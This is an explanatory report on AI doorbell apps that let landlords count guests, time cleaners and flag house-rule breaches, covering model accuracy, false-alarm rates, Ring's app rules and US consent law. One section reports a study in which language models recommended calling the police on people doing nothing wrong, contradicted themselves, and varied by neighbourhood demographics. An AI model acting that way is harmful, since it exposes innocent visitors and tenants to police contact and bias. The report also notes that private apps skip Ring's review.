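In October 2026, Amazon added a section on common failures to its Computer Vision Guidelines for developers. According to Amazon's summary, wide-angle lenses, high mounting positions, darkness, backlighting and low bandwidth all make AI models less accurate. The summary gives no error rates.

All of these conditions are common at front doors. A wide-angle lens distorts people near the edge of the picture, and a camera high on a wall captures mostly the tops of heads. At night, two people in dark coats can merge into one shape. Low sun behind a group turns everyone into silhouettes, and a slow connection often means heavier compression, which removes detail. Vision-language models can also hallucinate, so an app might describe a blurred suitcase as a dog.

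The error rate also depends on where the doorbell is mounted. Ring recommends a height of 48 inches (1.22 metres) and warns that the doorbell may detect motion inconsistently if it is much higher or lower. An app that starts only after a motion alert receives no video of people the doorbell missed, so the same app could have quite different error rates at two of a landlord's houses.

Ring's *program requirements* make developers responsible for any fines over false emergency dispatches or alarm signals. Wrongly telling a landlord that there is a fifth guest would not normally lead to such a fine, so this clause gives developers little reason to prevent false alerts about house rules.

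### How well cameras and sensors count people

Counting passengers at a bus door is like counting guests at a front door, because in both cases the software must work out who crossed and in which direction. *Recovering Origin Destination Flows from Bus CCTV* (2025) reports early results from Nairobi and Kigali. Under one set of conditions, the software counted 40 of 42 passengers correctly, missed two and added four who did not exist. Its total of 44 was off by two, although it made six mistakes. Under other conditions, it often lost track of people and undercounted by about 40%.

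The researchers reduced errors at the bus exit by counting people only while the door was open, so the software ignored passengers who stood near the exit while the bus was moving. A door sensor might help rental apps in a similar way.

*RateCount* (2025) reports a normalised error of about 0.08 for cameras at an atrium, a bus station and a building entrance, meaning that the typical error was roughly 8% of a reference value such as the average count. That is probably good enough for measuring crowds, but a host with a four-guest limit needs to know whether four or five people are inside. An average error from busy public places does not measure how often an app would get that right.

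Counting people is easier with a camera that watches a whole room than with a doorbell. *Experimental Study on Surveillance Video-Based Indoor Occupancy Measurement for Occupant-Centric Control* (Qaisar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on video from a research laboratory in China. The best method combined a person detector with a language model that corrected doubtful results, and it was 88% accurate. The researchers checked each count against the number of people visible in the frame, so missing someone outside the camera's view did not count as an error. Guests at a rental are outside the doorbell's view for almost their whole stay.

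A host could avoid indoor cameras by using a sensor that measures distances with laser light. In *PepDeTech* (2026), the best of three counting methods for such a sensor gave the exact number of people in 53.0% of frames and came within one person in 83.6%. Smoothing the counts over time might have improved these results, but the researchers did not do so. In a meeting room, the method was within one person in 299 of 300 frames. But in a space with black chairs and large black screens, which absorbed the light, it never counted more than three people, so a sensor with that fault would miss every breach of a four-guest limit.

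### Asking a vision-language model to count

A developer could skip the people detector and ask a vision-language model how many people are in a video. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 2,600 computer-generated videos of coloured cubes and spheres. The objects stayed still while the camera turned, and the models saw ten frames from each video. With five objects, GPT-5.4 gave the exact number in 95% of videos and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 93%. With 20 objects, GPT-5.4 was right in 7%.

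The best model was exactly right 27.6% of the time across all the videos, which had between five and 50 objects. Twenty people who looked at the same ten frames averaged 90.8% on a sample of 104 videos, so most of the scenes could be counted.

Many of the models' wrong answers were close. GPT-5.4 came within 10% of the true number in 70.5% of videos. That could be enough to detect a party, since a host with a six-person limit does not need to know whether 18 people came or 20. Other models gave certain numbers unusually often. LLaVA-Video-7B answered 10, 12, 20, 30 or 50 about 80% of the time and never answered 40. A landlord who saw only occasional alerts would be unlikely to notice this pattern.

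Real guests are harder to count than cubes because they walk around and stand in front of each other. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) found that models had more trouble when an image contained several types of object, and a doorstep might have people, luggage and a dog on it. But groups of fewer than five, which *CountVideoBench* did not test, should be easier to count. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may also count better.

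### Asking a model to judge behaviour

Some alerts depend on what people are doing. *SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 on 1,203 home-camera videos from public sources such as YouTube. Without extra guidance, the commercial models were right 57% to 71% of the time about whether a video showed something abnormal.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 81% of the abnormal videos, but the published results imply that it also flagged about 42% of the normal ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly flagged only about 6% of the normal videos but missed nearly three quarters of the abnormal ones. A landlord using Claude would get a lot of false alarms, while one using Gemini might wrongly conclude that nothing was happening.

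Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on surveillance clips of one to three seconds and found that it also raised too few alerts. With one general instruction to look for unusual behaviour in three-second clips, all its alerts were right, but it caught only 4% of the abnormal clips. When the researchers named specific behaviours, such as fighting, it caught 53%, and about one alert in five was false. An alert for a specific rule, such as "no bicycles in the hallway", will therefore probably catch more than a request to report anything unusual.

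Other changes in wording can matter just as much. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) tested a model that looked for falls in video from a heat-sensing camera. The model raised almost no false alarms in ordinary home life but missed many staged falls, and how many it missed depended largely on one cautionary sentence in its instructions. A separate detector trained on laboratory falls caught far more of the falls in that laboratory but raised false alarms many times a day in a home. The paper recommends retesting the instructions whenever the installation or the model changes. A landlord who rewords a house rule could unknowingly change its error rate.

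Models from 2026 can still report things that did not happen. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested four systems on 27 recordings from British police body cameras. For the system that did best overall, the recordings did not support 13.6% of the events it reported. It also attributed 27.7% of what people said to the wrong speaker, and any app that uses a doorbell's sound could make the same mistake. Police incidents are more chaotic than arrivals at a holiday house, so a rental app might make fewer mistakes.

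### Language models that recommended calling the police

An older paper, *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024), tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet on 928 real videos that Ring customers had shared publicly in 2019. Each video showed one person, and paid annotators had labelled 39.4% of the videos as showing a theft or a break-in, including attempts. The researchers gave each model up to ten frames per video and asked whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police. They asked each question three times per video.

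For videos in which the annotators saw no crime, GPT-4 recommended calling the police in 11.9% of its answers, Gemini in 38.5% and Claude in 43.0%. GPT-4's figure excludes refusals, which made up about 81% of its responses to the police question.

The models also gave contradictory answers. None of Gemini's responses identified a crime in progress, yet about 46% recommended calling the police. In one video, a person stood near a door looking at papers. GPT-4's answer was that there was no crime, but when the researchers asked about the police, it recommended calling them because the person appeared to be "suspiciously lingering". The annotators thought the person was waiting for someone to come to the door.

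Each pair of models gave different types of answer for between 30% and 77% of the videos. All three models were more likely to recommend calling the police for videos filmed at night. After accounting for what the person was doing and other factors, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend it in neighbourhoods with more white residents, even though the researchers had not told them where the videos came from. The study did not find that the models were more likely to recommend calling the police when the person had darker skin.

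The models in this experiment are now out of date. A survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), repeats the example of the person with the papers, but that answer comes from GPT-4. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that at least one newer model raises few alarms unless its instructions name a behaviour. They did not ask about the police, so it is unclear whether current models would still contradict themselves.

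Developers of rental apps can avoid part of the problem by asking the model factual questions, such as "Is there a dog in this picture?", because a landlord can check the answer by looking at the picture. A landlord can't check the answer to "Is this visitor suspicious?" in the same way, and that answer may depend on which model the developer chose.

### How small errors add up during a stay

Even a low error rate can produce a wrong guest count, because the count depends on every earlier crossing. As an illustration, suppose an app miscounts 2% of door crossings and each mistake is independent of the others. Four guests who each go in five times and out five times make 40 crossings. The chance of at least one error is:

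1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%

The result changes quickly with the error rate and the number of crossings.

| Share of crossings miscounted | 10 crossings | 40 crossings | 100 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 55% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 99% |

To keep the chance of any error in 40 crossings below 5%, the app could miscount no more than about one crossing in 780. The bus software made six mistakes while counting 42 passengers, and not in its worst conditions. At a 2% error rate, the app would make about 15 errors a year for a tenant who goes out and comes back once a day.

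An error does not always cause a false alert, because it may make the count too low or leave it within the limit. If half of the errors in the 40-crossing example made the count too high, the chance of at least one overcount would be about 33%.

In practice, errors are also unlikely to be independent. A group arriving at night in heavy rain might cause three mistakes, while a couple arriving on a clear afternoon causes none. For the same overall error rate, clustered errors affect fewer stays, but each affected stay tends to have several.

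### Why most alerts could be false

If most guests keep to the guest limit, even an app that seems accurate can send more false alarms than correct alerts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stays exceed the limit. An app that catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950 would send 45 correct alerts and 95 false alarms.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the limit | 45 | 5 | 50 |
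| Within the limit | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alerts, about a third, are right. The developer could still truthfully advertise the app as 90% accurate, because it classifies 900 of the 1,000 stays correctly. An app that never sent an alert would classify 950 correctly. To interpret an advertised accuracy figure, a landlord would need to know how often the app wrongly flags ordinary stays and how the developer measured this.

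Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more breaches. If the app wrongly flagged only 1% of ordinary stays, it would send about ten false alarms instead of 95, and more than 80% of its alerts would be right. If it caught all 50 breaches but still flagged 10% of ordinary stays, only 34% of its alerts would be right.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the type of property. At a large house popular for parties, perhaps 200 of 1,000 stays would exceed the limit. The original app would then send 180 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so 69% would be correct. A landlord whose guests are quiet couples would get a much smaller share of correct alerts from the same software.

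Test results can hide this effect. More than half of the *SmartHome-Bench* videos showed something abnormal, and about 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's alerts were right. If only 5% of the videos had shown something abnormal and the model's error rates had stayed the same, about 9% of its alerts would have been right.

### When the count is right but the conclusion is wrong

An app can count every crossing correctly and still mislead the landlord. If a courier carries a heavy parcel into a house with four guests, five people are inside for a minute or two. An app that sends alerts immediately would report a breach that did not happen, because the courier is not a guest.

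A short visit is harder to interpret. If two friends come for dinner and stay for three hours, the number of people inside rises from four to six. This may break a rule that limits how many people can be in the house, but not one that limits how many can sleep there. The app cannot tell from the video which rule applies, and a delay long enough to ignore dinner guests would also delay an alert about a party.

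A second door can make the total wrong even if the app makes no mistake at the first one. If one of four guests goes out the back door for a run and returns through the front, the doorbell app correctly records another entry and now shows five people in a house with four. The total can also be too low, because the count stays at four if extra guests come in through the back.

Monitoring workers has similar problems. A cleaner who drives to a launderette with the bed linen is still working, although the doorbell shows that they left. A cleaner who finishes at noon and leaves by the back door may seem to have stayed all afternoon. The front-door times could be accurate to the second in both cases, but they would be a poor basis for deciding what to pay.

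### Does it help if the landlord checks the video?

Developers can reasonably reply that an alert only prompts someone to look at the video. People are good at some of this work, as participants showed when they counted cubes and spheres in the study by Chapus and colleagues. Checking the 140 alerts in the example would take less than five hours at two minutes each. If the landlord recognised 90% of the false alarms and dismissed none of the correct alerts, 45 correct alerts and about ten false ones would remain.

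This works best when the video that triggered the alert shows whether the alert was right. A landlord can quickly see that the "dog" is a suitcase, or that 15 people have arrived with crates of beer.

Checking the video works less well for a running count, because the mistake may be in an earlier video or, if someone left through the back, in none. It also doesn't reveal the five breaches that the app missed, because the landlord got no alert to check.

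People may also trust the software too much. Mustafa and Husain cite earlier research showing that people rely too heavily on automated aids, and they argue that developers should test whether human review works instead of assuming it does. A landlord who reads that a visitor is "suspiciously lingering" before watching the video may be more likely to agree. An app could reduce this risk by showing the video before the description.

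How carefully landlords check probably depends on how many alerts they get. A host with one house and two alerts a year has time to watch both videos. A property manager with hundreds of homes may be tempted to send guests a standard warning without watching the video, especially at one in the morning. If the manager automates the warning, nobody checks the video before the guest receives it.

If the video does not make clear how many people are staying, the landlord can ask the guest. A guest who went for a run and came back through another door can explain that in one message, although a guest hiding extra people could give the same explanation.

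## Do Ring's own rules allow landlords to monitor people this way?

Ring bans apps for stalking and secret surveillance, but its rules probably allow a host to count guests, time cleaners' visits and receive alerts about house-rule violations. The rules bind developers rather than landlords, and they mostly require consent from the account owner.

The main document is Amazon's *Ring Appstore Permitted Content Policy*, which developers must follow under their contract with Ring. It does not mention tenants, guests or landlords. Amazon published the policy in April, and its release notes up to 20 November list no changes to it.

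### Which kinds of surveillance Ring bans

The ban closest to the uses in Puri's article covers apps designed to track specific people for stalking, harassment or intimidation. Amazon's examples include apps marketed for tracking ex-partners or "secretly surveilling roommates or employees". A tenant is in a similar position to a roommate if someone else controls the camera at their home, so Ring could reasonably apply this ban to an app advertised for spying on tenants.

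Products for hosts can avoid the ban fairly easily because it depends on what an app is for. Ring could accept a loitering alert in an app for shops and reject the same alert in an app for watching an ex-partner. Minut advertises its monitoring openly and lets guests use the doorbell during their stay. Lumeo is a general tool whose marketing doesn't suggest stalking, although a landlord could use its search feature to follow one visitor.

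Developers have some responsibility for how customers use their apps. Under the program requirements, they must not allow anyone to use an app for illegal, "inappropriate, or potentially harmful" behaviour, and they must promptly restrict customers who do. According to Amazon, they must also give the general public a way to report abuse. A tenant or guest could make a report without the landlord's help, but would first need to know which app the landlord had connected. The watermark on the app's images includes the app's name, but this helps only if the tenant or guest sees one of the images.

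The policy also bans "covert third-party surveillance", but this protects the Ring customer rather than guests. It stops apps from giving someone else access to the customer's camera without the customer's knowledge and consent. A tenant who owns the doorbell could rely on this if a landlord tried to get secret access through an app. If the landlord owns the doorbell, the landlord is the customer and the ban does not protect the tenant.

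### Does a guest count contain personal data?

Another Amazon rule could help people on camera more directly by prohibiting apps from deriving personal data about them without "explicit consent". Amazon's examples are matching faces with social media profiles, checking licence plates against government vehicle records, and collecting biometric data. Amazon does not define personal data in the policy or specify whose consent an app needs.

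A simple head count probably falls outside this rule, because "five people inside" does not identify anyone. This is less clear for a flat with one tenant, where a count of two at three in the morning reveals something about a person the landlord can name.

Whether an app needs explicit consent to log a cleaner's hours may depend on whether the app or the host adds the cleaner's name. If the app records motion at 11:05 and 12:50 and the host remembers who was due that day, the app has recorded only the times. If the app takes the cleaner's name from a schedule and attaches it to those times, it has created a personal record, which would require explicit consent on an ordinary reading of the rule.

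An alert tied to a named booking is also likely to contain personal data, because it links an identifiable guest to a possible breach of the house rules. A host could ask the guest for consent at booking, but that wouldn't cover any friends the guest brings. An app also has no practical way to ask a courier for consent before the doorbell starts recording.

Ring probably does not apply the rule this strictly. If every person in a video had to consent, few apps that analyse people could work at a front door. Ring encourages developers to build visitor logs, attendance checks and apps for "parking enforcement" in residential communities. It may therefore enforce the rule mainly against the kinds of app in the rule's examples, though the wording would still let Ring apply it more strictly to a particular app.

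The policy has a separate provision for workplaces, which makes employers responsible for giving employees "appropriate notice" and getting any consent that local law requires. So Ring expects some customers to monitor their staff. It is unclear whether the provision covers a self-employed cleaner, who has no employer at the house.

### Whose consent the policy requires

Most of the consent rules concern the Ring customer, as the table shows.

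| Activity | Who must agree or receive notice |
|---|---|
| Connecting an app to a camera | Ring customer |
| Using surveillance features across several properties | Ring customer |
| Recognising faces | Ring customer |
| Reading licence plates | Ring customer, and also drivers if the app tracks company vehicles |
| Deriving personal data about people on video | Not specified |
| Monitoring employees | Employees must receive notice, and must consent if local law requires it |

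A landlord who owns the account can give nearly all of these consents. For example, developers must make an extra disclosure if "end users" would not expect an app to need certain personal data. A landlord who installs an app to count guests will almost certainly expect it to analyse them. The guests might not expect this, but the disclosure appears on the landlord's phone.

This makes sense for a homeowner who connects an app to a camera at their own front door, because the customer is also the main person on camera. It works badly for rentals, where they are usually different people.

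### Facial recognition and licence plates

In April 2026, Localogy reported that Ring allowed no facial recognition or licence plate readers in the store, but the written policy allows both, with restrictions. Ring may have relaxed its rules after April, though the release notes do not mention this, or Localogy may have simplified a description of the restrictions. The written policy is the better guide to what landlords could find in the store, because developers have to follow it.

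According to Amazon, an app may recognise only people the customer has enrolled by tagging them individually. It may not enrol someone automatically because they appear often, come with a ready-made database of faces, or compare faces with outside sources. One of Amazon's examples of a violation is an app that identifies delivery drivers from profile photos on delivery companies' websites.

These restrictions would stop an app from telling a landlord the name of a stranger at the door, but they might not stop a landlord from tagging a tenant's partner and getting an alert at each visit. The facial recognition rules require the customer to agree to the identification but do not mention asking the person being identified. The general ban on collecting biometric data "without consent" could require the partner's permission, but Amazon does not explain how the two rules apply together.

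An app that counts guests by their faces, like the one from Vacation Rental Technologies, would be harder to get approved because it has to analyse people the host has never enrolled. Its developer could argue that the app doesn't identify anyone and only tells faces apart to avoid counting someone twice. But Ring's policy treats measurements of facial features as biometric identifiers, so the app would still have to meet the rules for biometric data. It is unclear whether the policy applies to the existing app, which is listed outside Ring's store.

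Lumeo's search feature finds matching clips when a customer clicks on a face. It is similarly unclear whether Ring would treat this click as enrolment or as an attempt to recognise someone who was never enrolled. A search based only on clothing may not count as facial recognition.

Ring's rules allow apps to read licence plates for purposes such as opening a gate, charging for parking and checking whether parking spaces are free. They prohibit apps from using plates to build profiles of people's "movements, habits, or behaviors". A landlord could therefore use an app to let tenants' cars into a garage, but the app could not use plates to record which nights a tenant's partner stays over.

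Ring's rules have no equally specific ban on using motion at a front door to learn someone's habits at a single property. This is the main function of Routines. A landlord could learn much the same about a tenant from the door as from the tenant's car, although Ring's rules are stricter about the car.

The policy covers apps, but Ring's own Familiar Faces feature also recognises people. Hale (2026) reports a class action over that feature in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*.

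### Landlords with several properties

Ring generally bans apps that combine data from several customers to follow a person from place to place. But an exception allows an app to offer surveillance features across all of one customer's properties if the cameras belong to a single Ring account, the features are off by default, and the customer turns them on after being told how they work. Ring must also have approved the features, and they must comply with the rest of the policy.

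If a rental company had 60 flats in four buildings and kept every entrance camera on one account, an approved app could search all four buildings for the same visitor. The company would have to turn the feature on, but the exception does not require it to tell the tenants.

Ring's policy bans apps from matching people across separate Ring accounts. If a property manager works for five owners who each have their own account, an app is not allowed to match people across those accounts, even if the manager has permission to use all of them. The ban covers clothing and other "appearance data" as well as faces, and developers are not allowed to get around it by linking accounts or sharing login details. The policy does not appear to stop a company from putting all its own cameras on one account from the start.

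The rules also limit what landlords can share with each other. Hosts in the same town might want a shared list of guests who have damaged houses, with an alert when one of them appears at another host's door. Ring prohibits apps from sharing watchlists across customer accounts and from using community databases of "suspicious persons". A host could still warn another host by text message, since the policy covers only apps.

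Ring can withdraw the exception from any developer if it decides that a feature poses too great a risk to "customer trust". This standard refers to customers rather than tenants, although tenants might welcome such a decision.

### How Ring checks an app

Before an app can appear in the public store, its developer must complete a long questionnaire on privacy and legal matters. According to Amazon's *Certify Your Ring Application*, the developer must state what data the app collects, which AI models it uses, whether it uses customers' data to train them, and which other companies receive the data. The developer must also explain how it monitors the models' performance and what safeguards apply to automated decisions. Ring's reviewers then create an account with the developer, connect the app and test it.

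This gives Ring a chance to spot an app that openly breaks the rules. On average, Ring reviews 90% of submissions in less than 48 hours. That may be long enough to check the app's paperwork and try its main features, but a review that short is unlikely to show how often a guest count is wrong over a week of bad weather. Amazon's certification guide lists no minimum accuracy requirement.

Ring reviews apps that use biometrics more closely. Their developers must explain why they need each biometric identifier, show how customers give consent, describe how they delete the data, and confirm in writing that they comply with biometric privacy laws. Developers of facial recognition apps must also assess the privacy risks and confirm that they do not use outside databases of faces. Ring can ask for an independent security audit, and it may reject an app even if it meets all the stated requirements.

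An app that counts people without recognising them might avoid this extra review. In its advice on preparing a submission, Amazon mentions "advanced analytics" as a category that gets heightened scrutiny. But the policy's detailed sections cover only public safety apps and surveillance technologies, such as biometrics and licence plate readers. It is unclear whether Amazon would class a guest counter as advanced analytics.

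Developers must resubmit an app if they change how they use data or add a feature that customers can see, but not if they only fix bugs or make the app faster. Amazon's list of changes that need certification does not include rules that a landlord creates inside an existing app. Ring could therefore approve Lumeo's workflow builder once and never see a workflow that a landlord later makes to look for a tenant's dog.

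Amazon says the developer contract also lets Ring act after an app goes on sale, by asking for access to the developer's systems and records to check compliance and by restricting the app if it breaks the rules. It is unclear how often Ring uses these powers.

There is also little public information about rejected apps. The FAQ on Amazon's *Ring Developer Portal* gives only one reason for rejections, which is that submissions lacked items on a checklist. The checklist is mostly technical and includes working web addresses and a suitable logo. The FAQ does not name any rejected apps or mention rejections for surveillance. A developer whose app fails gets an explanation and can resubmit it as many times as needed.

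### Private apps skip the review

Landlords could avoid certification by using a private app. Each private app is limited to ten Ring accounts, but this does not limit the number of cameras or homes, so the company with 60 flats on one account would use only one of the ten places. Amazon recommends private apps for "internal tools for a single organization", which could include software that a property company commissions for its own buildings.

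The developer of a private app must accept the same contract, according to Amazon's *Configure Phase*, a guide to creating apps. The bans on stalking and on tracking people across accounts therefore still seem to apply. But Ring does not check a private app first, as it does a public one. The developer provides only a name and an optional icon for the app's page, while a public app also needs a description and links to its privacy policy and terms of service.

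Ring might be most likely to discover a problem with a private app through a complaint. But tenants would not find the app in the store, and they might not know who made it. The developer may also be the landlord's own employee or contractor, who has little reason to end the landlord's access.

Private apps also bypass the state-by-state restrictions that developers can set for public apps in the US. If a developer kept a public facial recognition app out of a state with strict biometric privacy laws, a private version would still work there, although the state's laws would apply.

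Public apps can also run on a few customers' cameras before certification. Ring lets up to ten accounts connect real devices to a test version without paying for the app. Developers need this to find faults before a wider release, but if a tester is a landlord, tenants may be the first people to appear in the test.

### Who is responsible for the footage

Ring is responsible for sending data to the developer securely. After that, Ring says, "the developer (not Ring)" is responsible for the data's security and use. So if someone hacks a developer's server and steals videos of guests, Ring would consider the developer responsible.

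Amazon's program requirements oblige developers to take reasonable security measures, tell Ring about unauthorised access and cooperate in dealing with it. Developers who leave the Ring Appstore must delete the customer information they received from Ring, unless the customer has explicitly agreed to let them keep it or the law permits them to.

Developers must also delete a customer's data when the customer or Ring asks. The content policy requires them to delete backups and archived copies too, make sure that any other companies they shared the data with do the same, and confirm the deletion to the customer.

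Disconnecting an app does not delete the footage the developer already has. In the FAQ, Amazon advises developers to "archive important data" for audit purposes when a customer removes a device. A landlord who wants the old footage deleted should therefore ask the developer.

Ring's deletion rules let customers have videos deleted, but they do not clearly require a developer to delete a video when a guest or anyone else on camera asks. The landlord, as the customer, could have a video deleted even if the guest wanted to keep it, perhaps to show that an alert was false. Privacy laws may give guests or tenants further rights.

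### Ring's safeguards and its critics

Ring defends its app store by citing several safeguards. Customers see a list of the data an app will get, choose which cameras to share and can stop sharing at any time. Ring also says that it vets every third-party app through certification and requires developers to sign agreements to protect data. Private apps skip certification, but Ring does not mention that exception in its explanation.

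These are useful protections for an account owner. Someone who installs an app to watch a swimming pool can refuse to share the bedroom camera, and a developer that secretly sold the videos would break its contract. Ring could also remove the app from the store, which a customer would struggle to do alone.

Critics have reason to doubt how well contracts work without other controls. In May 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Ring of letting any employee or contractor watch customers' private videos. According to the FTC, one employee spent several months viewing thousands of recordings from cameras in places such as women's bedrooms and bathrooms, until another employee noticed. The agency also said weak security had let hackers access the videos, live streams or account profiles of about 55,000 US customers.

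Ring's contracts already banned misuse at the time, according to BTW Media's account of the complaint. But the FTC alleged that until July 2017, no technical or procedural controls stopped workers from downloading and sharing recordings. The app store differs in that an app can reach only the cameras a customer has selected. But once a developer has copied a video, Ring again depends largely on the developer to follow the contract.

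Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and delete certain videos and the algorithms it had developed from them. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC later announced refunds of more than $5.6 million to customers.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) also requires Ring to run a privacy and security programme for 20 years. Ring must limit and record its workers' access to videos, test its security regularly, and choose service providers that can protect the data they receive.

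These obligations may not extend to app developers. The order excludes recordings that an authorised user has made available to someone other than Ring, and an account owner arguably does this by connecting an app. Ring could also argue that the developer works for the customer and is not Ring's service provider. If those arguments are right, the order protects a guest's video from misuse by Ring's employees, but not the copy on a developer's server.

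The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the settlement's restrictions as "much-needed". It also objects to Ring more broadly because storing footage from millions of private cameras in one company's systems makes mass surveillance easier. The app store could reduce this concentration by sending some footage to other companies, but it also creates more copies and gives more companies access to them.

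In its 2026 review of a Ring doorbell, the Mozilla Foundation described Ring's privacy record as "one of the worst in the consumer camera space". It criticised the company for leaving end-to-end encryption off by default and for automatically starting a trial of its AI subscription on new doorbells. It also said that Ring had given footage to police 11 times in one year without a warrant or the user's consent, under a policy for emergencies. The review does not discuss the Appstore, so it is evidence of Ring's general approach to privacy but not of how well the company checks apps.

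The Mozilla Foundation credits Ring with detailed controls over which areas a camera records. It advises owners to use these controls, turn off audio and keep recordings for as short a time as possible. If the landlord owns the account, a tenant would have to ask the landlord to make these changes.

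## Does the law require the consent of tenants, guests and workers?

In most of the United States, a landlord can use a doorbell camera outside a rental to count people without their consent. Consent matters more if the camera is inside the home, if it records private conversations, or if an app recognises faces in a state such as Illinois. Guests who book through the large rental platforms and employees in some states should get notice of a camera, but notice does not let them refuse it.

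No federal law deals specifically with landlords who use AI to analyse video of a rental. The rules come from state law, contracts and court decisions about older kinds of surveillance, so whether consent is required depends on who is being recorded and where the camera is.

| Who and where | Usual position in the US |
|---|---|
| Tenant, inside the home | The landlord needs the tenant's clear consent |
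| Tenant, at the home's only door | Consent is usually unnecessary for video, but long-term tracking carries some legal risk |
| Tenant, in a shared hallway | Consent is usually unnecessary for video |
| Guest, inside the rental | The main platforms ban cameras |
| Guest, at the front door | The main platforms require disclosure but not separate consent |
| Employee | Some states require notice |
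| Self-employed cleaner | Workplace notice laws usually do not apply |
| Anyone having a private conversation | At least one speaker must consent to a recording, and in some states all of them |
| Anyone whose face an app recognises | Illinois requires written consent, and a few other places have their own limits |

### Tenants inside the home, at the door and in the hallway

Most residential leases in the US carry an implied promise of "quiet enjoyment", under which the landlord must not substantially interfere with the tenant's use of the home. In *Andrews v. Mobile Aire Estates* (2005), a California appeals court said that minor inconveniences are not enough. A tenant who objects to a doorbell camera would therefore need to show how it affected their use of the home, for example that friends stopped visiting because the landlord kept sending messages about them.

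A tenant could also sue for intrusion upon seclusion, a privacy claim that most states recognise. The tenant must show that the landlord intentionally intruded on something private in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Much depends on whether the tenant had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the place being monitored.

Tenants have a strong case against monitoring inside their homes. In *Hamberger v. Eastman* (1964), a landlord had hidden a listening device in a couple's bedroom. The New Hampshire Supreme Court allowed the couple to sue without having to show that anyone had listened. Hiding a camera in a bedroom or bathroom may also be a crime.

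Tenants have little privacy in a shared hallway, because neighbours and delivery drivers can already see who is there. In *United States v. Nohara* (1993), a federal appeals court held that a resident had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the hallway of a high-security apartment building. That case was about police, but it would probably help a landlord with a visible security camera. The landlord's position would be weaker if the camera had a view into a flat whenever the door opened.

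A court's treatment of a camera at a home's only door is harder to predict. Anyone on the street can see a tenant come home, but a camera can record every arrival and departure for a year. Courts have disagreed about police cameras that record homes this way. In *Commonwealth v. Mora* (2020), the highest court in Massachusetts held that aiming hidden cameras at two homes for 62 and 169 days was a search under the state's constitution. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that recording a home for about 18 months was not a search under the US Constitution.

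These constitutional limits apply to the police, not private landlords. But a tenant's lawyer could use the reasoning in *Mora* that a long record of someone's front door reveals much more than a passer-by would learn. An AI app strengthens this argument because it can find patterns in months of video without the landlord having to watch it.

A landlord can reduce the legal risk by describing the camera and the app in the lease. If the landlord adds them after the tenant signs, the tenant has not agreed to either. The tenant also cannot consent on behalf of visitors by signing the lease.

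### Recording conversations at the door

Recording sound can create more legal trouble than recording video. The federal Wiretap Act prohibits using a device to record a private conversation unless at least one participant consents. A landlord is not part of a doorstep conversation between a tenant and a visitor, so the landlord's consent does not count.

Several states have stricter rules than federal law. California, for example, requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording. A lease in which the tenant agrees to the doorbell's audio recording might satisfy federal law but not California's, because the visitor has not agreed.

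The landlord could reply that people who talk in front of a visible doorbell do not expect privacy. This would be more convincing for a loud conversation beside a busy pavement than for a quiet one at the end of a long drive. A landlord who only wants to count people can avoid the problem by turning off the audio.

### New York City's tenant data law has an exception for cameras

New York City's Tenant Data Privacy Act (New York City Council, *Local Law No. 63*, 2021) is probably the US law that comes closest to protecting tenants from this kind of tracking. It regulates "smart access systems", which let people into a building with a key fob, phone, fingerprint or face. According to *Privacy Law Essentials* (2021), a summary by the law firm Hinshaw, the Act applies to apartment buildings that use these systems. It bars owners from using entry data to harass or evict tenants.

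New York City's *§ 26-3004 Privacy policies* also requires the owner to give tenants a written policy, in plain language, that lists what data the system collects, how long the owner keeps it, and which other companies receive it. Tenants would want the same information about a doorbell app.

The Act probably does not require the consent of tenants, guests or workers for doorbell camera video. It defines authentication data as the data a system collects when it lets someone in, and excludes video from cameras that monitor an entrance but do not open the door. The National Law Review, a legal publication, also describes video systems that do not grant entry as outside the Act. If a tenant comes home at 2 a.m., the Act protects the key fob record but not the doorbell video of the same arrival.

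If an app used the doorbell to recognise a tenant's face and unlock the building, the camera would be part of the access system and the exception would no longer apply. The exception would still cover a landlord who only receives alerts.

The same gap could appear elsewhere in the state. The New York State Senate's *S. 10635*, a bill on electronic entry systems, has an almost identical exception for cameras that monitor entrances.

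General privacy laws can cover camera data that tenant laws leave out. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives tenants, guests and workers a right to know what personal information a business collects and why, usually by the time it is collected. But the law applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above about $26 million and to those that trade in personal data on a large scale. It may therefore require a national rental company to explain its camera app, but it probably doesn't apply to someone who rents out two houses.

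### When a guest limit can break fair housing law

The federal Fair Housing Act prohibits landlords from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin or familial status, which mainly means having children under 18. It does not stop landlords from limiting the number of people in a home, but a landlord can break the law by setting a limit that unfairly excludes families or by enforcing an ordinary limit unevenly.

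A tenant can have a claim under the Fair Housing Act because of a visitor's race. In *Woods-Drake v. Lundy* (1982), a federal appeals court held that a landlord had broken the Act by evicting white tenants because they had Black guests. Suppose a camera app covers 20 flats and reports extra people at 12, but the landlord warns only three tenants, all of whom have Black visitors. Even if the app treats every flat the same way, the landlord has treated the tenants differently.

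The app's records could help the tenant prove it. Without them, the tenant might never learn that nine other flats had exceeded the limit. The landlord could also use the records to show that everyone who exceeded the limit got the same warning.

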